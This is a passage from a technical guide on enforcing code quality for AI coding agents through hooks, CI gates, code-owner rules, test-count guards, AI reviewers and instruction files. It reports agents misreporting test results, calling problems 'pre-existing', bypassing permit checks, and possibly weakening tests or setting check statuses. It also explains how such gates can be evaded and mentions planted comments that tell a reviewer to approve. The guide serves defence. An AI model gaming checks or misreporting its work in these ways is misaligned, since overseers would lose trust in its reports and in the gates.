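The number in the fourth line matters because test tools usually exit with code 1 when a test fails, but Claude Code blocks only on code 2 and treats 1 as a fault in the hook. A hook containing only `npm test` would therefore let the agent finish with failing tests. A mistyped path or a timeout has the same effect. Teams can now set many hooks to block the action when the hook itself fails, but not end-of-turn hooks, because the agent can't repair a hook that won't run. Claude Code also ends the turn after eight blocks in a row with no tool call in between, so the agent can eventually stop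 even if the check still fails.

Developers can turn off their own hooks, but not those an administrator has installed for the whole organisation. Neither kind runs for a colleague who uses a different agent.

### Before a commit

Git can run a script before each commit and cancel the commit if the script fails. Anyone making a commit can skip the script by adding `--no-verify`, as Git's manual explains. Git also doesn't activate these scripts when someone clones a repository, so each clone needs its own setup.

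*GenAI-based development platform* explains why a pre-commit script is still useful. Its author had given Claude Code a checklist that included linting, type checking and a perfect score from CodeScene, a code-quality tool. Claude Code often tried to justify leaving problems unfixed, for example by calling them "pre-existing". The author then put most of the checklist into a pre-commit script, along with the tests and a scan for passwords and keys. Dead-code detection stayed on the checklist because the agent has to interpret its results. CodeScene also checks each pull request, but now rarely finds anything because the script catches most problems first.

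### Why CI repeats the local checks

Local checks give the agent feedback while it still has the relevant code in its context, so it can fix a mistake immediately. CI gives assurance to people who did not watch the agent work. The CI server starts with a clean copy of the project, which exposes problems such as an uncommitted file or a package installed only on the agent's machine. It also runs the checks even if somebody skipped them locally.

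*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes that a test result should count only for the exact version of the code that was tested. The proposal has no field results yet, but the problem it addresses is common. An agent may run the tests, get a pass, and then make one last edit to tidy up, so the final version is untested.

An agent's own report is even weaker evidence. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) describes a pull request in which GitHub's Copilot agent reported that all tests passed while CI still failed. After more attempts, the developer accepted the change with two checks still failing.

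CI may also have to wait for a person. GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor, and by default someone must click a button before CI runs on its changes (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). This helps protect passwords and other secrets that CI jobs may have access to. Administrators can waive the approval to get test results on Copilot's work sooner.

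### From an available check to a gate

CI checks are binding only if a failure blocks the merge. When it does, CI works as GitLab's *AI-Assisted Development Playbook* describes it to teams: "Prompts are suggestions. CI is a gate." Cynthia and colleagues examined 6,819 merged pull requests by agents in open-source projects, with data up to August 2025. The projects' core developers merged 11.2% of theirs without running any checks and another 16.5% with failed CI. For less involved developers, the figures were 19.1% and 20.0%. Some failures may have been unrelated to the change, but the projects still allowed the merges.

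On GitHub, an administrator can make a check required, which disables merging until it passes. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes a strict and a loose version. If one agent renames a function while another adds a call to it under the old name, each change passes on its own, but the program breaks once both are merged. The loose version lets both merge, while the strict version requires the second change to include the latest main code and pass again. If CI takes ten minutes, the strict version limits the team to about six merges an hour. A merge queue raises the limit by testing several changes as a group.

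A required check can show success even when the tests have not passed. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, a job reports success if a condition in its configuration causes it to be skipped. If the test job depends on a build job and the build fails, GitHub skips the tests, and the merge may go ahead. Any person or program with write access can also set a check's status, so an agent with that access could mark the tests as passed. To prevent this, the team can accept the status only from a particular app.

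### Protecting the checks themselves

An agent that can't pass a check may be able to change it instead. It could loosen a lint rule, rewrite a test or remove the test step from the CI configuration in the same pull request as the faulty code. GitHub tells reviewers of Copilot's work to be especially alert to changes in the folder that holds the CI configuration.

A more reliable protection is to require an owner's approval for such files. The web shop could list them in a file called CODEOWNERS:

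```
/.github/                  @shop/maintainers
/eslint.config.js          @shop/maintainers
/tests/acceptance/         @shop/maintainers
/test-count-baseline.txt   @shop/maintainers
```

The list is not binding until an administrator requires owner approval. GitHub's *About code owners* explains that GitHub reads the list from the branch that will receive the change, so an agent can't avoid an owner's review by removing that owner in the same pull request. Once merged, however, the removal would apply to later pull requests, so the list needs an owner too. Here the first line covers the list if it is in the `.github` folder. GitHub skips lines with invalid syntax, so a typo can remove a file's protection.

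The team should also cancel approvals whenever new commits arrive. Otherwise, an agent could get a harmless change approved and then add to it.

GitHub can reject every commit that touches particular files, which suits files that rarely change. GitHub's *About rulesets* describes how named reviewers can grant exceptions. Blocking changes to all test files would be a poor rule, because agents should be adding tests. The risk of deletion may also be smaller than people fear. *Testing with Coding Agents* found that in merged Java pull requests, the odds of deleting tests were 23% to 49% lower when an agent was involved. The study left out unmerged changes, so it doesn't show how often agents tried to delete tests. Teams can lock a small set of acceptance tests and use a ratchet for the others.

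### Ratchets and the test-count guard

A ratchet is a check that fails if a measure gets worse than its previous value. It suits old code that could not meet a fixed standard. If the web shop has 400 casts, a ratchet can reject the 401st without requiring anyone to remove the first 400. When somebody removes ten, the limit drops to 390.

GitHub has a preview feature that blocks a merge if test coverage falls by more than a chosen number of percentage points. Only a setting of zero makes this a true ratchet. With a setting of one, twenty changes could each reduce coverage by one point and pass, because GitHub always compares each change with the current main code. Teams can also set a minimum coverage level, which limits the total decline.

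GitLab's playbook recommends a test-count guard because agents sometimes delete failing tests. A short CI script counts the lines in the test output that report a passed or failed test, and fails if the total is below the number in a baseline file. The playbook provides a label that skips the check for legitimate deletions.

The guard catches an agent that simply deletes a test. It fails to detect several other ways of getting rid of one:

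- The agent changes the expected price in the discount test from 180 to 20, so the count stays the same.
- It deletes a difficult test and adds a trivial one.
- It lowers the number in the baseline file or deletes the file. The script makes no comparison if the file is missing.
- It deletes tests that the baseline doesn't include yet. The script never raises the baseline, so if the file says 400 and the project now has 450 tests, an agent can delete 50.

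Counting the tests in the main code on every run, instead of storing a number, would solve the last two problems. Detecting weakened tests requires a different measure, such as the mutation score, or a reviewer who reads the changes to the tests.

### A gate that passed a blank site

Meiklejohn (2026), in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, describes a gate that failed in both directions. He had spent three weeks building a system to slow down the coding agents he used on Zabriskie, his app for discussing live concerts with friends. CI rejected any pull request without a valid permit, a file that declared the scope and risk of the change and pointed to evidence such as passing tests.

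Agents skipped, broke or bypassed the permit nine times. Meiklejohn first responded with more instructions in AGENTS.md, then added a hook that checked the permit before each push. But the hook was optional, and an agent had no reason to install it for the task it was doing. The hook also checked the files in the working folder instead of the commits the agent was pushing, so invalid permits still reached CI. A later version generated new evidence at every push, then blocked the push because the evidence file had changed, so nobody could push anything.

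The gate was working by April 2026, when an agent added an animation to the chat. Its code broke a rule of the React interface library that a component must call certain functions the same number of times each time it is drawn. The app crashed as soon as a page finished loading, so every page went blank during a live concert. The change had a permit, and its tests had passed because they covered only the loading screen.

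Undoing the change through a pull request would have meant waiting about ten minutes for the permit check and CI. Meiklejohn instead restored earlier versions directly at the hosting company. He has since added a browser test that fails when a page raises an uncaught error.

This is one developer's account, but other teams could easily make the same two mistakes. The permit showed that evidence existed, but not that it concerned the behaviour at risk. Loading one page in a browser and waiting for its content would have been better evidence than the permit. The gate also treated a rollback to an earlier version like new code, although that version had already worked for real users. A team can prepare a faster route for rollbacks, open only to a few named people, and run the full checks afterwards. Koch recommends that such exceptions cover one specific action and expire.

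### Strict gates or quick correction

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI uses few blocking gates because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that this would be irresponsible in a team that makes few changes. The team still enforces its architecture mechanically, with linters and structural tests. Lopopolo doesn't report how many defects reached users, and the product was then an internal beta with hundreds of users.

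Whether a gate is worth its delay depends on how often it catches something and how much that saves. Let *p* be the share of changes with a defect that the gate would catch, and *L* the extra cost of dealing with that defect after the merge. Let *w* be the cost of waiting for each change, and *f* the average cost per change of handling false alarms. The gate pays for itself if:

*p* × *L* > *w* + *f*

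Suppose the shop's browser tests take 10 minutes, catch a defect in one change out of 50, and lose another half a minute per change to false alarms. The gate is then worth having if an escaped defect causes more than 10.5 ÷ 0.02 = 525 minutes of work, or nearly nine hours. A misplaced button causes far less work than that, while a fault that shows customers each other's addresses causes far more. The threshold falls if the agent can do other work while it waits.

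*L* depends partly on how easily a team can undo a mistake. A team can revert a change to a page in minutes, but it can't recall a confirmation email, and it can't restore a deleted database column without a backup. A leaked password stays leaked even if the next commit removes it, so the secret scan should block the code before it leaves the developer's machine.

Whether to block a change or correct it after merging depends partly on how often the code changes. In a busy project, a blocked change delays the work that builds on it, while a correction can arrive within minutes. In a quiet one, a gate delays little, and a fault may stay in the main code for days before anybody touches it. But Lopopolo's team merged only about ten pull requests a day on average, which a ten-minute CI run could easily handle. The team was short of people's attention, so his argument applies mainly to gates that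 need a person to clear them. Merging quickly is also risky because agents copy patterns they find in the code and can spread a bad one before anybody corrects it.

People are also more likely to bypass gates that are too slow or raise too many false alarms. OpenAI makes this point about its AI code reviewer, and accepted that the reviewer would find somewhat fewer problems in exchange for fewer false alarms.

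A team can apply both policies in one codebase. The web shop could require every check and an owner's approval for payments, login and database changes, where errors are damaging or hard to reverse. For page wording and layout, it could require only the type checker, the linter and a test that each page loads. It could run the full browser tests after the merge and undo any change that fails them.

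## AI reviewers

A change can satisfy every fixed rule and still do harm. Suppose the web shop's developers ask for a page where support staff can look up a customer's orders, and the agent writes:

```ts
// orderStore.ts
export function ordersByEmail(email: string): Promise<Order[]> {
  return db.query("select * from orders where email = $1", [email]);
}

// handlers/support.ts
app.get("/support/orders", request => ordersByEmail(request.query.email));
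```

This code compiles. It passes the linter because the handler reaches the database through the order store, and it passes a test that looks up a known address. But the new function doesn't require a signed-in customer. If customers can also open the page, anyone can read another person's orders by entering that person's email address. An AI reviewer reads the change as a colleague would, so it can catch this problem even though nobody has written a rule about it.

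### From a change to a list of findings

The reviewer starts with the diff, which lists the lines that the change adds and removes. The diff isn't enough here, because whether customers can open `/support` depends on the web server's configuration file, which the agent didn't touch. A reviewer with only the diff has to guess, and it raises a false alarm if that file already restricts the page to staff. Trębacz (2025) reports in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's own reviewer, that access to the whole repository gives much better reviews than the diff alone.

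The reviewer also needs criteria. By default, Anthropic's managed reviewer looks for bugs that would break production and ignores formatting and missing tests. A team can change this in a file called REVIEW.md, which the service copies into the prompt of every agent that takes part in the review. The web shop's file might contain:

```markdown
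## Always report
- Any new way to read orders that skips the check on who is asking
- Log lines that contain an email address

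## Never report
- Anything the linter or the type checker covers
- Files under src/generated/

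## Evidence
- Give the file and line behind every claim about behaviour.
  The name of a function is not evidence.
```

Anthropic's service then runs several agents in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem in the diff and the surrounding code. In the web shop, one agent could follow the new route to the server's setup file and find no check for staff there. A separate verification step tests each suspected problem against what the code does, to remove false alarms. The service merges duplicates and sorts the remaining findings into three grades: bugs to fix before merging, minor issues, and bugs that were there before the change.

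The author gets a summary and a comment on each line concerned. The shop's might read:

```
Important  handlers/support.ts:2
Any customer can read another customer's orders by changing "email".
Nothing restricts /support to staff (server.ts:31).
```

An author agent can treat this like a failed test, edit the code and push again. If the team has chosen a review after every push, the next review closes the comment once the problem is fixed. The service doesn't react to replies, so disputing a comment has no effect. Anthropic suggests a rule that later reviews report only important findings, because a one-line fix can otherwise lead to repeated comments on style.

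The agent that wrote the code should check a review finding before acting on it. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. One interviewee described AI comments that look plausible but make no sense, leading people to change correct code and introduce problems. An agent that treats every comment as an order will make this mistake more often than a sceptical colleague.

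### One reviewer or several

A team can run the same review several times, assign each reviewer a speciality, or give one reviewer a more detailed procedure.

The detailed procedure has the weakest support. Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 review five files, mostly code that controls what AI agents may do, in which a quality engineer had already found eight problems. In one condition, Claude followed a written protocol with four areas to examine and a second pass to challenge its own findings. In the other, it got one sentence asking for all design and security defects. Claude fully identified two of the eight problems when following the protocol and none when given only the sentence.

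But both reviews had run in the same session, and whoever scored them knew which was which. Kwon repeated the comparison three times in separate sessions, with a grader that wasn't told which instructions each review had used. The protocol now scored 6 out of 24 and the sentence 5 out of 24. A larger test of 184 runs added files with publicly disclosed security defects and compared two models. The protocol scored 6 percentage points below the sentence, a gap that could be due to chance, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 17 points above the smaller Haiku 5.5. The protocol's length, about 54 kilobytes, may have cancelled out some of the benefit of its structure. A team with money to spend on reviews would still do better to buy a stronger model than to write a longer general procedure. This doesn't apply to the shop's REVIEW.md, which contains project facts that no model would have without it.

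Several reviewers do find more defects than one does. In another of Kwon's experiments, a single session found 57% of the defects in five files, and three sessions with different personas found 84%. This doesn't show that the personas helped, since three ordinary sessions would probably also have found more than one. The developers in Newman and colleagues' study considered multiple passes or multiple agents very useful for making AI review more precise, although some interviewees said different passes or agents sometimes caught the same issues.

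Cursor's reviewer, Bugbot, relied on repetition when it launched. According to a description by the company that a customer quotes in the forum thread *Bug bot efficiency*, it made eight passes over the same change with the parts of the diff in a different order each time. It then discarded any bug that only one pass had found. The effect of this vote is easy to calculate if the passes are independent. Take a real defect that each pass finds 30% of the time, and a false alarm that each pass raises 5% of the time:

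| Rule | Chance of reporting the defect | Chance of reporting the false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Report anything found at least once | 94% | 34% |
| Report anything found at least twice | 74% | 6% |

The vote removes most of the false alarms, along with about a fifth of the real findings. It also removes problems that are hard to spot, so it suits reviews of everyday changes better than security reviews.

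Specialist reviewers have short criteria, so a reader of the report knows what the review covered. Böckeler, for example, runs a data-handling review on her dashboard with rules such as "no user names should ever be sent to the web frontend". It is hard to know what a general review covered, and even reviewers sold for general use differ in what they look for. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) classified samples of comments from 300 open-source projects and found that 99% of Cursor's were about defects, compared with 20% of Claude Code's.

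### Reviewing a whole codebase

Design problems often build up over many changes, each of which looks acceptable. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, Böckeler describes two attempts to find such problems, both with Claude Opus 4.7. In the first, she gave the model only the counts of imports and calls between files, and the results were poor, as described in the section on linters. The model objected to the component she had made central on purpose, and also to a data format that the interface and the server shared, which is a common way to keep the two consistent.

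For the second attempt she used a published set of review prompts by Vlad Khononov and let the model read the code. The findings were much better. Two pages fetched their data through shared code, but the third had its own version. Every layer of the program passed on the chat space and the date range as separate values, which is why an earlier change to the date picker had touched more than 40 files. Login code that showed sample data to users who had not signed in was in a module meant only for connecting other modules, where somebody adding a route could easily overlook it. The model also correctly classed the two heavily used files from the first attempt as justified.

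Böckeler then ran the review again with import and call counts added, without showing the model its first report. The counts mostly confirmed what the model had found by reading, but the second run reported an issue the first had missed. She concludes that an important analysis is worth running more than once. She doesn't say how many findings were wrong, and this is one project judged by one person. Still, she had built most of the application without such a review, and she thinks the agent had been adding to its technical debt all along.

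An AI reviewer that checks changes and has access to the repository might have caught the third page's duplicate code. The repeated parameters are harder to catch that way because every file that passed them on followed the existing pattern. Periodic review can reveal the whole pattern, but only after agents have had weeks to copy it. Böckeler would like to run the modularity review on the files in each commit but hasn't tried it yet.

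Reviewing a single change sometimes uncovers older bugs too. Anthropic says its reviewer was checking a change to encryption code in the storage system TrueNAS when it found an existing bug in neighbouring code that wiped the stored encryption keys at every synchronisation.

### How many problems reviewers find

A reviewer's recall is the share of real problems it reports, and its precision is the share of its reports that are real problems. Some evaluations also weight problems by severity. For example, *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) counts one critical problem as much as eight minor ones.

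Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, traced 174 known bugs in Python projects to the pull requests that introduced them. They gave these pull requests to nine reviewers, and the best two found about a third of the bugs. Both found nearly half of the high-severity bugs but only about a quarter of the medium ones. These two reviewers used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, which are well behind the newest models, so current reviewers may do better. The projects had merged all of these pull requests, so the bugs had already escaped any checks they had at the time. However, the researchers had removed bugs that a model judged impossible to infer from the code.

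The commercial reviewer Gemini Code Assist found 8% of the bugs, although language models rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team that reads only the comments would think well of it. To learn what a reviewer misses, a team has to test it on changes with known defects, such as those that caused the team's past incidents.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan et al., 2026) measured how well AI reviewers agree with human reviewers. The researchers turned 234 human review comments into tests, had a coding agent revise each pull request according to an AI review, and ran the tests on the result. Revisions based on Claude Code's reviews passed 32% of the tests, compared with 25% for Devin, 23% for PR-Agent and 20% for Codex. Codex produced far fewer comments to read, with 1.8 per pull request compared with Claude Code's 7.3.

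Two of the researchers checked 92 of the other comments by hand and considered 84% useful, so these low scores don't mean that the other comments were bad. The AI reviewers commented on unusual inputs and on tests more often than human reviewers did, and less often on design, documentation and maintainability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the last three depend on conventions that projects rarely write down.

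Scores were higher on a third benchmark, reported in *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), where seven models had recall between 34% and 63% and precision between 46% and 63%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest recall, but four of the other six models had higher precision. Each benchmark defines a "real problem" differently, so a score on one is a poor guide to a score on another.

Developers report similar results. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 54% said that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time, and 35% said that the comments were inaccurate at least that often. Yet 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% thought it had made them worse. Using AI for review was not associated with less trouble keeping up with the number of pull requests. This doesn't show that the tools fail to save time, because people who have more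 trouble may be more likely to use AI.

### How many comments people act on

Companies that sell AI reviewers usually publish the share of comments that people act on, which is easier to measure than recall. The result depends heavily on what counts as acting. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, counted how many of 54,713 comments in open-source Python projects somebody had marked as resolved. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, published by Cursor, had a language model judge whether the author had addressed each comment before the merge. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) reports how often comments led to code changes within OpenAI. Zhong and colleagues looked only at comments that suggested specific code and checked whether similar code reached the merged program.

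| Source | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | Somebody marked the comment as resolved | Copilot 73%, Cursor 67%, Codex 55% |
| Zhao | A model judged that the author had addressed it | Cursor 78%, Copilot 47%, Codex 45%, Gemini 31% |
| ZenML | The author changed code in response | OpenAI's reviewer 53% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The suggested code was merged | AI reviewers 17%, people 57% |

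Copilot's rate is 73% in one row and 47% in another. The two rows cover different projects and define the rate differently, and marking a comment as resolved takes only one click. Zhong and colleagues' measure is stricter than it looks, because it doesn't count cases where the code's author accepts the criticism but writes a different fix. In a sample of unadopted AI suggestions that people had replied to, this had happened in 24% of cases, and the suggestion was wrong in 29%.

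Cynthia and colleagues' study doesn't support Zhao's treatment of unaddressed comments as false alarms. They read 470 discussions of comments still marked as open. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment without closing it. In 112, the developer rejected the comment because the code was intentional, and in only 67 because the comment was wrong. The 112 rejections show that a reviewer can flag deliberate choices when nobody has told it the reasons for them.

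In Zhong and colleagues' data, merged AI suggestions also added more code than human ones, averaging 0.24 lines each compared with 0.09. AI suggestions slightly increased the complexity of the file, while human ones slightly reduced it. These effects are tiny, but they could become noticeable if an agent applies hundreds of suggestions a week.

### Cost and delay

Anthropic's managed review costs $15 to $25 on average. At $20, reviewing each of the roughly 1,500 pull requests from Lopopolo's team once would have cost about $30,000 over five months. Reviewing after every push would have cost several times that. Other products are faster, such as Bugbot, which finishes 90% of its reviews in under three minutes, according to Plushcap's *Bugbot is now over 3x faster, 22% cheaper*, a summary of a Cursor announcement.

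The number of review rounds can matter more than the length of each. In the forum thread *Bugbot doesn't catch all issues on first pass*, a Bugbot customer complains that three successive reviews each found new bugs, all of which had been in the original commit. By the third review, 45 minutes had passed. Running several passes at once and reporting all the findings together uses as much computing time, but the developer waits only once.

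The number of findings per line also varies with the size of the change. Anthropic reports an average of 7.5 findings on changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 on changes of fewer than 50, which works out to at most 7.5 findings per 1,000 lines in the large changes and at least 10 in the small ones. Large changes may contain more routine code. But if the AI reviewer misses more in them, as people tend to, splitting the work into smaller pull requests would help both AI and human reviewers.

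### Why most complaints can be wrong

Precision depends on both the reviewer and how common defects are. Suppose a reviewer examines 100 code fragments, 5 of which contain a defect. It finds 80% of the defects and wrongly flags 10% of the good fragments.

- Correct complaints: 5 × 0.8 = 4
- False alarms: 95 × 0.1 = 9.5
- Share of complaints that are right: 4 ÷ 13.5 ≈ 30%

If only one fragment in 100 has a defect, the share of warnings that identify real defects falls to about 7%. The same reviewer therefore becomes more annoying as the coding agent improves, because a smaller share of the reviewer's warnings are correct.

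This is why the verification step is worth running. If it removes nine in ten false alarms and mistakenly removes one in ten real findings, 3.6 correct complaints and 0.95 false alarms remain. About 79% of the complaints are then correct, and the reviewer's recall drops only from 80% to 72%.

By the same figures, a clean review without verification lowers the chance of a defect from 5% to about 1.2%, since 86.5 of the 100 fragments get no complaint and one of these has a defect. If the reviewer found only a third of the defects, like the best ones in CR-Bench-v2, the chance would fall only to 3.8%. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people and not act as gates. A team could still reasonably block a merge when the reviewer demonstrates a leak of customer data, but waiving human review of payment code because the reviewer reported nothing would be unwise.

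### Resubmitting until a review passes

Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts a bad change one time in ten, and an agent is told to keep working until the review passes. After each rejection, it makes a superficial edit and resubmits the change. If the reviews are independent, the chance that ten in a row reject it is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%, so the change has a 65% chance of being accepted within ten attempts. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to exploit the reviewer, because repeating the review until it passes makes a mistaken acceptance more likely.

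Resubmitting lets the most bad changes through when each review is independent of the earlier ones. If the reviewer instead always accepts the same 10% of bad changes and always rejects the rest, resubmitting makes no difference and only that 10% gets through. Real reviewers are probably somewhere in between, since repeated reviews of the same code find some of the same problems.

The shop can prevent this by keeping findings open between rounds, so that the next review must check whether each earlier problem is fixed instead of starting afresh and perhaps missing it. The shop can also pass the change to a person after, say, three rejections. Requiring several clean reviews in a row is less attractive. Three independent reviews would let through only one in a thousand bad changes, but if each has a 10% false-alarm rate, they would also block 27% of good ones.

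### When the author and the reviewer are the same model

A reviewer built on the same model as the coding agent may misread a requirement in the same way, as may a second agent that writes the tests. Using one model for both coding and review is common. OpenAI's reviewer and coding agent use the same Codex model, as Trębacz explains. Zhong and colleagues found that in 94% of 928 conversations where an AI agent reviewed AI-written code, the agent was reviewing its own work.

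Kwon argues that author and reviewer share blind spots because they share their training, but didn't compare a model's reviews of its own code with those of another model. The experiments do show that reviewers miss some problems consistently. All of the repeated reviews by Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the same three problems in a documentation file, one of which was that the file broke off in the middle of a section. In the larger test, neither Haiku nor Opus found any part of three of the 16 problems, with either prompt. Paying to run the same reviewer again is unlikely to help with such problems.

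Using a different model helps somewhat. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the best single tool handled 32% of the human concerns and all four together handled 41.5%. The tools differ in their harnesses as well as their models, and a second run of the best one would also have added something, so the gain from changing the model is less than 9.5 percentage points. All four tools missed the other 58.5% of the concerns. The section on how the four tiers combine explains how to calculate the effect of such overlapping misses.

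A model can catch some of its own oversights. When Pereira and colleagues had models criticise and revise their own reviews, every model found more of the known bugs, by 3 to 13 percentage points. The gains for GPT-5.2, which performed best without self-criticism, were small enough to be due to chance.

A reviewer could also notice a problem but judge it too leniently because the code resembles its own. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng showed that language models can rate their own summaries higher than other summaries that people consider equally good. Judging summaries is more subjective than judging bugs, so the effect may be weaker in code review.

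The easiest precaution is to run the review in a new session. A reviewer that continues the author's session has read the author's reasons for the change, while one in a new session has to find support for them in the code. Kwon's data include an example that involves grading findings rather than reviewing code. The original reviews had given seven findings the highest severity. New sessions of Claude, which had a fixed definition of each grade and did not know where the findings came from, gave none of them that grade. Gemini and GPT-5.5 agreed. One of the seven was plainly a false alarm, because the supposed security hole made the program refuse everything. The new sessions and the definitions seem to have been enough to lower the grades, without a different model. A team that blocks merges based on the number of serious findings should therefore define "serious" and have a separate session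 assign the grade.

### Comments that vouch for the code

A language model reads comments in the code as part of the same text as its instructions. Suppose the agent had written this above the new route in the web shop:

```ts
// Staff only. The gateway checks this; approved by the security team.
```

The comment may be true, out of date or invented. An author agent can write a false one because it assumed that such a check existed. An outside contributor can write one to mislead the reviewer, or add a sentence telling the reviewer to approve. A pull request description that praises the change can have a similar effect. CR-Bench-v2 and Zhang and colleagues' benchmark both use ordinary pull requests without planted text of this kind, so a good score on either doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will resist such text.

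The evidence rule in REVIEW.md helps here, since a claim in a comment is no better evidence than a name. The reviewer has to find the line in the gateway that performs the check, and if there is none, the comment is worth reporting. A team can also have the reviewer check a copy of the change with the comments removed, then compare the findings. Removing comments also removes useful information, such as why a strange-looking line is intentional, so this extra review works better as a second opinion than as the only review.

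### Asking for proof

A test can settle many disputes between an author and a reviewer. In the web shop, the reviewer could write one that signs in as one customer, asks for another customer's orders and expects a refusal. If the test passes, the reviewer drops the complaint before anybody has to read it. If it fails, the leak is real, and the author agent can work on making the test pass. The test can then stay in the suite to catch the leak if a later change brings it back.

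Proof is just as useful for deciding whether a fix worked. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, tested several ways of doing this on artificial histories of small Python programs, with 441 review comments. One rule, which treated a comment as resolved once the line it referred to had changed, wrongly did so in 73% of the cases where the problem remained. Checks written from the review comments alone made this mistake in 13% of cases. Because they ran again whenever relevant code changed, they also caught 88% of the problems that came back after a fix. A rule that stopped checking after the first success caught none. Real projects are messier than these programs, so the size of the advantage may not carry over.

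The remaining 13% come mostly from tests that are too narrow. In Alenezi's illustration, a function should reject any quantity that isn't positive, but the reviewer points out that it accepts −3. A first fix rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A test that checks only −3 passes, so the problem looks solved. The reviewer should therefore test the rule that was broken as well as the example that revealed the problem.

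Many good review comments have no failing test to support them. Zhang and colleagues turned 234 human comments into tests, but only 18% of the comments led to tests that run the code. The other tests inspect the source text, for instance to check whether a field has a certain type. Böckeler's modularity review recommended combining the chat space and the date range into one object, which would not change how the dashboard behaves. A team that accepted only findings with a failing test would have rejected this one, so it also needs a person to read the argument for design advice and decide.

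## Written instructions and style guides

Written instructions reach the agent before it chooses a design or decides which functions to call, whereas an AI reviewer checks the change after the agent has written it. These instructions include files such as AGENTS.md, style guides that a team originally wrote for people, and longer documents that the agent opens when a task needs them.

### How an instruction file reaches the model

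An instruction file is plain text, usually with a few headings and lists. When a session starts, the harness looks for a file whose name it recognises and copies the contents into the prompt, before the user's request. The model receives a rule such as "Request handlers go through the order store" in the same sequence of tokens as the task, the source files and the test output, because it has no separate channel for rules.

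Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md and Codex reads AGENTS.md, so a team whose developers use both must keep two files consistent or have one refer to the other. Harnesses also embed the text in the prompt in different ways, so the same rule may reach two models in different forms (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026, *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*).

Instruction files are the usual way to configure an agent. Galster et al. (2026) found 2,853 open-source repositories that configure one, of which 2,586 have an instruction file and only 42 have hooks. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of GitHub repositories, the median project has 818 words of instructions, and one in ten has more than 3,000.

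### Nested files and documents on demand

A project can also have instruction files in subfolders. The web shop might keep general rules in the AGENTS.md at the top of the project and rules about SQL in `src/store/AGENTS.md`. Codex joins the files from the top folder down to the one where it starts, so the most specific text comes last. Claude Code loads a subfolder's file only when the agent reads something there, which keeps the SQL rules out of a session about page layout.

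This saves space, but an agent that writes its own database helper in another folder may never open the store's folder and so never see the rule it is breaking. A rule about which code may use a module therefore belongs at the top of the project, while rules about the module's internals can stay beside it. Cursor also lets users attach a rule to certain paths or file types. *Cursor Rules in Research Computing* recommends one focused file at the top and, for larger projects, several smaller ones.

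An instruction file can also point to longer documents, which take up no context until the agent opens them, but the agent has to decide to do so. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) lists unexplained links among the common mistakes, and quotes one guide's advice to "pitch the agent on why and when to read the file". In the web shop, "Before changing anything that returns money to a customer, read docs/refunds.md" is better than "See docs/refunds.md" because it states when the file is relevant. Skills work similarly, with a short description that is always in the prompt and longer instructions that the agent loads when the description fits the task.

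### Competition for attention

A language model computes each new token from a weighted mix of the text before it. In each part of the model that does this mixing, the weights add up to one, so one passage can gain weight only if others lose some. Models learn during training to give irrelevant text very little weight. But most of an instruction file could be relevant, and the model has to identify which lines apply to the code it is writing.

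*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) varied the configuration file and measured how often agents followed one target instruction. According to a summary by Tsuchida and colleagues, compliance fell as the session went on and the agent produced more code, but it did not change with the file's length or structure, the position of the rule, or the presence of a conflicting rule. The agent's own output may therefore weaken a rule's effect more than the neighbouring rules do. Long sessions also lead to compaction, which can remove instructions from early in the conversation.

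A rule can also conflict with the task itself. Tsuchida and colleagues cite a study of open-source projects' rules on AI contributions. When a project's rules required the agent to refuse to contribute but the user asked for a contribution, none of the four models ever refused, even with the exact wording of the rule in the prompt.

### Many rules at once

A longer instruction file gives an agent more rules to break, even if the length doesn't make it less likely to follow each one. If an agent follows each of *n* rules with probability *p*, independently of the others, it follows all of them with probability *pⁿ*. With twenty rules at 95% each, the agent follows all of them only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time.

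| Each rule followed | All of 5 rules | All of 20 rules | All of 50 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% of the time | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 85% of the time | 44% | 4% | Under 0.1% |

The bottom row is closest to what Tsuchida and colleagues cite from another benchmark, where agents followed individual rules 80% to 86% of the time. Twenty rules is not many for a project. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,310 rules from 83 open-source projects, and the largest group of projects had between 20 and 49. To follow all twenty rules in 95% of sessions, an agent would need to follow each one 99.7% of the time.

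The calculation assumes that every rule applies to every task, which is rarely true, and that failures are independent. If all the failures fell in the same few sessions, the agent would follow all twenty rules in up to 95% of sessions. If it always followed nineteen rules and never followed the twentieth, the average would still be 95%, but the agent would not follow all twenty in any session. The second case is easier to repair because the team has only one rule to fix.

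### How often agents follow instructions

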